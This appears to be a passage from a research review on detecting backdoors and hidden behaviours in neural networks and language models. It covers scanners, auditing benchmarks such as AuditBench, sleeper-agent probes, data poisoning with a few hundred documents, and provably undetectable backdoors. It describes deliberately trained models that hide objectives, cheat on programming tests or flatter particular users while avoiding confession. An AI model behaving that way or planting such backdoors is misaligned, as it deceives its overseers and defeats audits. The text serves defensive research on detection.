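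Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. As with the linear probes, even a 1% rate could produce more false alarms than real detections, because most public models are presumably clean.

The scanner also makes assumptions about the target behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it needs no knowledge of it. Its last step uses one test for nearly identical answers and another for insecure code. A model that switched to French would give different French answers to different questions, so both tests might miss it. The researchers suggest adding tests for other behaviours.

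They also ran an older scanner, BAIT, which looks for the planted reply. It detected 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for the new scanner. With about a dozen models in each family, the scanners differ by roughly one model per family.

The scanner and Qin and colleagues' method look for different things, so these detection rates do not show that the scanner is better. The scanner recovers a string that the model has memorised. A trigger such as "any mention of fruit" has no single string to recover, though a person reading leaked training examples might still spot the topic. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same models.

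### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden behaviour and another tries to identify it. The target is usually a tendency, such as flattery, and may have no trigger. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden reward-seeking objective. It is hard to tell from four teams which tools helped, and the same people cannot repeat the game once they know the answer.

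In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with a language-model agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten predictions and succeeded if any of them matched the behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

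With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tools needed no access to the model's internals:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Write many messages as if the target were the user | 53.2% |
| Continue many answers from a supplied opening | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target. Neither did the logit lens, a much simpler tool that converts intermediate activations directly into likely words. *AuditBench* therefore gives no evidence that sparse autoencoders beat simpler tools. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that automated investigators often do better by supplying the start of a model's answer than by examining its internals.

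SAEs helped in some cases. One group of models expressed scepticism whenever a conversation turned to specific AI legislation. For one version, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's active features included AI governance and criticism of government. But the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs by supplying the start of many answers.

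The hidden behaviour most like a backdoor was a tendency to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No tool that reads or changes internal activations helped find it. But when the target wrote messages as the user, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then asked how the target treated people from other companies. This raised success to 14 or 15 of 16 runs for two versions of the model. The first step of the scanner also relies on the model reproducing situations it saw in training.

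The SAEs had a less favourable test than the three best tools. The SAEs read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, so a feature for Anthropic researchers was unlikely to appear. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts, and the agent could suggest what to cover. Without that help, they scored about 35%, no better than chat alone. A fairer comparison would apply the SAEs to the varied prompts too.

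The agent also failed to use some of the evidence it had. When auditing a model that cheats on programming tests, it saw SAE features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent. A poor audit result may therefore reflect the investigator as well as the tool, and a stronger investigator might get more from the same features.

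### What a good benchmark needs

The benchmarks above differ in what they control for:

| Benchmark | Clean models tested | Simple baseline | Tester who does not know the answer | Variety of implants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | None | None | Automatic scoring | 36 classifiers, patches only |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | None | Edge detector; random guessing | 1,000 people | Three types, one network |
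| Qin and colleagues | None with the planted replies | None | One model of three | Three simple triggers |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 13 | Two older scanners | Automatic, without the trigger | Two behaviours, several model families |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | None | Chat alone | Agent | 14 behaviours, four kinds of training |

Testing a tool on a clean model shows how often it appears to succeed when there is nothing to find. This matters in *AuditBench* because the agent makes ten predictions and is not penalised for wrong ones. Ordinary chat models often flatter users, and an agent that always listed flattery would be counted as correct on every model trained to flatter. Running the agent on the unmodified Llama model would show how many of the 14 behaviours the agent predicts anyway. For triggers, a stricter control is a model trained on the same unusual string with normal answers,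 which Petrowitsch and colleagues used. The last step of the scanner should not flag such a model, since the string would not change its answers, but this needs testing.

The baseline should get the same information and effort as the tool it is compared with. For a method that starts from the planted reply, the baseline is a guess at the trigger based on that reply. For a method that already has triggered prompts, it could be one of the linear probes that work well on the sleeper agents. *AuditBench* shows how much effort matters, because help with writing prompts raised the success rate of plain text completion from about 35% to 58%.

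A tester who knows the trigger can easily see it in a long list of features, as the Mars example suggests, so a test can overstate how well a tool works. Choosing the layer, penalty or prompts after seeing the results creates the same problem. Sheshadri and colleagues reduced it by developing their tools on 12 of the 56 models. Scoring the tools only on the other 44 would fully separate development from testing.

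The way a model was trained can change the result as much as the choice of tool does. In *AuditBench*, the easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with them, averaged over all tools. It succeeded on 22.2% of runs with models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On these harder models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Several tools would have looked much more useful if the benchmark had included only the easier models.

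Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that interpretability tools can give different results on models whose planted behaviour is equally strong. They examined 19 small models into which other researchers had planted three harmless quirks with different training methods. The logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The 19 models share only three quirks, so they are not independent cases, and a correlation cannot show that lost knowledge hid the quirk. But the result is a reason to measure how much planting a behaviour damages the model.

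They propose checking that a test model still answers ordinary questions well, that its reasoning reads like the original's, and that its activations on unrelated text do not reveal the planted behaviour. Of 11 earlier projects they reviewed, all measured the planted behaviour, but none fully reported the general quality of the model's chat. Wang and colleagues also suggest a way to limit the damage, by averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

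$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}, \qquad 0\le q\le 1 .$$

A smaller $q$ brings the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour. Researchers could test the same tool at several values of $q$ to find out whether it detects the behaviour or the side effects of planting it. The distinction matters outside these benchmarks, since *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from SAEs on behaviour that nobody had planted.

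## Are planted triggers a fair test of rare behaviours that nobody planted?

Planted triggers are a fair test of only some claims about unplanted behaviour. They can disprove the claim that a surrogate with a good average fit preserves everything the network does. But a tool that finds planted triggers may still miss natural ones, because most planted triggers are unusually strong. An attacker can also make a backdoor far harder to find than anything ordinary training is likely to produce, so a tool that misses such a backdoor might still find natural failures.

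### How strongly networks learn planted triggers

Casper and colleagues warn that finding their trojans may be much easier than debugging a real network, because planting a trojan tends to create a strong link between trigger and response. They cite Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, who measure how strongly a network learns a feature of its training data. Take an image that contains the feature, and let $g(k)$ be how clearly a model favours that image's label, averaged over such images and over models that trained on exactly $k$ others with the feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

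$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave them all the same label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more marked images a model had trained on, the more clearly it favoured that label on other marked images. The number of marked images did not affect its predictions on clean images.

They then assume that a trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of images, and search for poisoned data on that basis. For eight attacks on CIFAR-10, they looked for groups of training images that most reinforced one another, without knowing which images carried the trigger. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one case) and retrained. The retrained models classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11% to 76% before. If natural features had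 been much stronger than the triggers, the search would have removed the wrong images. This supports the warning from Casper and colleagues, though only for small photographs and one network architecture.

Some planted triggers are weaker. Casper and colleagues relabelled about one image in 1,500 for each natural-feature trojan, such as the fork. That was twice the rate for patches, yet these trojans worked less than half as often as the patches. A fork is probably a less reliable signal than a pasted emoji, because it looks different in every photograph and usually appears beside objects that point to the correct label. Casper and colleagues think natural features may be the most realistic of their three types, which is a reason to give those results more weight.

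Planted triggers can also stand out inside a network, as the coding sleeper agent's did in Anthropic's probe experiments. The direction that best separated coding questions with the trigger from those without it hardly separated other questions in the same way. The model behaves normally on those other questions whatever the year, so the direction seems to reflect what the model is about to do, not only the date in the prompt.

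Anthropic cautions that planting the behaviour may itself have made the signal so prominent. This is plausible, because the training taught the model to answer coding questions differently based on the year alone, and ordinary data rarely contain such a clean contrast. Nobody knows whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show a comparable signal.

### How many examples a model needs

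Gaperon's triggers are more realistic in two ways. The developers planted them during pre-training, when a model acquires much of its natural behaviour. The triggers also reuse parts of the network that produce ordinary French and German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that dangerous backdoors may similarly use abilities that safety training normally suppresses.

Planting a trigger in pre-training takes few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents of ordinary text followed by a trigger and random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. The number of examples mattered much more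 than their share of the training data, since 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning gave the same result. When Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. The distillation experiments by Sumit and colleagues did not settle whether this also holds for distillation. If it does, adding clean prompts would not protect a student model from a fixed number of triggered ones.

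This is compatible with the argument that an average loss gives rare inputs little weight. A large network can probably learn an exception without giving up anything else, so even a small weight is enough after a few hundred examples. A sparse dictionary has a limited number of features and must leave something out, so the trigger's share of the data should matter more for the dictionary.

The Apertus models, another openly released family, may show what happens with fewer examples. Antoun and colleagues report that the pre-training data included 50 planted conversations, repeated twice, meant to make the models answer in German after a trigger. They could not trigger the behaviour reliably in early tests, and they suggest that there were too few examples. That fits the experiments by Souly and colleagues, where 100 documents were not enough, but the planted behaviours differ, and repeated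 conversations offer less variety than separate documents.

Later training may also have weakened the Apertus trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a partly trained model switch from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The attack's success rate gradually fell from nearly 100%, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive realistic safety training.

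Researchers seldom study half-learned triggers like this one because they usually choose models in which the backdoor works. The planted triggers they study are therefore stronger, on average, than a natural association that may appear in only a few inconsistent training examples. A fairer benchmark would plant the same trigger with different numbers of documents, from about 100 to 250, and measure how each tool or surrogate performs as the backdoor weakens.

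### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

At the other extreme, a planted backdoor can be harder to find than any natural failure is likely to be. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a classifier whose answer anyone with a secret key can change by altering the input very slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at telling this classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove two main results:

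| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can use | Answers to any inputs they choose | All the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or the planted clique problem is |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions. The planted clique problem is to determine whether a random network contains a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but no efficient solution is known.

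The black-box result matters even to interpretability researchers, who can read the weights. They might detect the backdoor, but without the key, no efficient method could find a working trigger or any other input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The white-box result also rules out efficient detection, whether by a probe, a sparse dictionary or any other method, but only for networks much simpler than those in use today.

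*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box result to pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that it is hard to detect slightly increased variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

A pre-trained network has no known distribution of clean weights, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with copies of the original that have random noise added to some of the weights. If the original separates its classes by a large enough margin, these noisy copies give the same answers as the original and count as clean. They then prove that no efficient test can reliably tell the backdoored classifier from a noisy copy.

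In the paper's experiments, the backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and three existing detectors did only slightly better than chance. But the backdoored classifiers lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. A noisy copy that gives the same answers as the original should lose none, so accuracy could help expose the backdoor unless the actual noisy copies lost about as much. The guarantee also describes what happens as networks grow, and it may be weaker at practical sizes.

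A surrogate can lose a backdoor that nobody could have detected. An undetectable trigger must be extremely rare in normal data, or an inspector could find it by testing accuracy. A student trained from fresh weights on clean inputs would therefore probably not inherit the backdoor, just as it usually doesn't inherit an ordinary rare trigger. Starting from a copy of the teacher would be riskier, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that further gradient training leaves it unchanged, as Goldwasser and colleagues prove.

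Ordinary training data probably cannot hide a behaviour this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. For such a backdoor to work, the model must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and obtain a model that responds to nearly the same inputs, so a rule that is easy to plant this way cannot be hard for the defender to learn.

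Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was simple, but both stayed at chance when recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

Natural behaviours also come from training examples, so the same reasoning suggests that they are not cryptographically hidden. But the theorem assumes the defender has a representative set of triggered inputs with correct labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown failure does not have. It also covers only inputs like those in the training data, whereas many natural failures occur on unfamiliar inputs. Kaneko notes that detecting a backdoor and finding a first trigger are separate problems.

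### Triggers in models that nobody poisoned

Trigger-like patterns are common in ordinary models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 models from the internet, mostly image classifiers, with no known poisoning. The team looked for a fixed way of changing the input that makes a model assign most inputs to a chosen wrong class, while people still recognise the original class. They found 315 of these natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

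In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong label on 94% of the 50,000 validation images. In a sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the predicted sentiment of 90% of test reviews. Tao and colleagues think the main cause is the composition of the training data.

Existing scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 natural ones, while detectors built by Tao and colleagues found 315. This is the most direct evidence that success on planted triggers need not carry over to natural ones. The evidence is limited, however, because the new detectors cover many kinds of change, some of which the older scanners were probably never meant to find.

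Many of these triggers also come from an optimiser searching for whatever fools the network, much like the universal adversarial perturbations that Wang and Zhao discuss. Such a patch need not correspond to anything the network learned from particular examples. Khaddaj and colleagues describe clearer cases of learned associations. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

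They also planted a natural-looking trigger by pasting hats onto correctly labelled pictures of cats. A hat then pushed the network towards "cat" on other images. They conclude that no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature unless it makes assumptions about the data or the attack.

Backdoor scanners also flag natural features, which complicates the use of clean models as controls. *EX-RAY* (2021) presents an add-on for these scanners that tries to discard such features. They are false alarms when checking whether someone attacked the model, but useful results for an auditor looking for unplanted failures. A scanner could therefore improve its score on a planted-trigger benchmark by filtering out the results this auditor needs.

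None of the distillation or sparse-dictionary experiments discussed so far tests whether a surrogate reproduces a known failure of a normally trained network. The closest results are indirect. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s without seeing any, which shows that an unplanted ability can survive distillation under conditions where a planted trigger would usually disappear. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary lacks features for some London boroughs, but this does not show whether a model running on the dictionary's reconstructions would lose its knowledge of them.

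For image classifiers, a direct test would be to distil the networks in which Tao and colleagues found natural triggers, using clean images, and then try those triggers on the students. Trying them on independently trained networks too would show how often the triggers work without being inherited. For language models, researchers could collect prompts that cause a rare error and check whether a student and a full replacement model with no error terms make the same error.

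### Which conclusions carry over

The distillation loss depends on the teacher's outputs, whatever caused them. So when the loss explains a result about planted triggers, the same explanation should apply to natural behaviours that are similarly rare and relate to ordinary inputs in a similar way. For example, if the transfer data contains photographs that trigger a natural failure, the student should learn that failure, as students learned the natural image triggers that Lee and colleagues used.

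When a student loses an arbitrary trigger such as "tq", that is weaker evidence that it will lose natural behaviour. The inputs that prompt a natural behaviour usually share features with common inputs, as a 3 does with other digits, and the student can learn from those. Arbitrary strings are therefore a pessimistic test for students trained on clean data. They can show that rare behaviour may disappear even when the student's overall agreement with the original network is high, but not how much natural behaviour a typical student loses.

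When a tool searches for hidden behaviour, failing to find a planted trigger is usually more informative than finding one. A tool that misses a strong, simple trigger under favourable conditions will probably also miss a weaker natural association of the same kind. This inference is less certain when the planted trigger is a meaningless string and the natural trigger is a familiar concept, because a sparse dictionary may already have a feature for the concept. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much failure on their benchmark should count against a tool.

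A tool's failure to find a cryptographic backdoor doesn't show that it would miss natural failures. Ordinary training uses no secret key and isn't designed to hide anything, so a tool could find every natural failure in a model and still miss a backdoor of this kind. If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out an efficient test that could certify any model from an untrusted source as free of backdoors.
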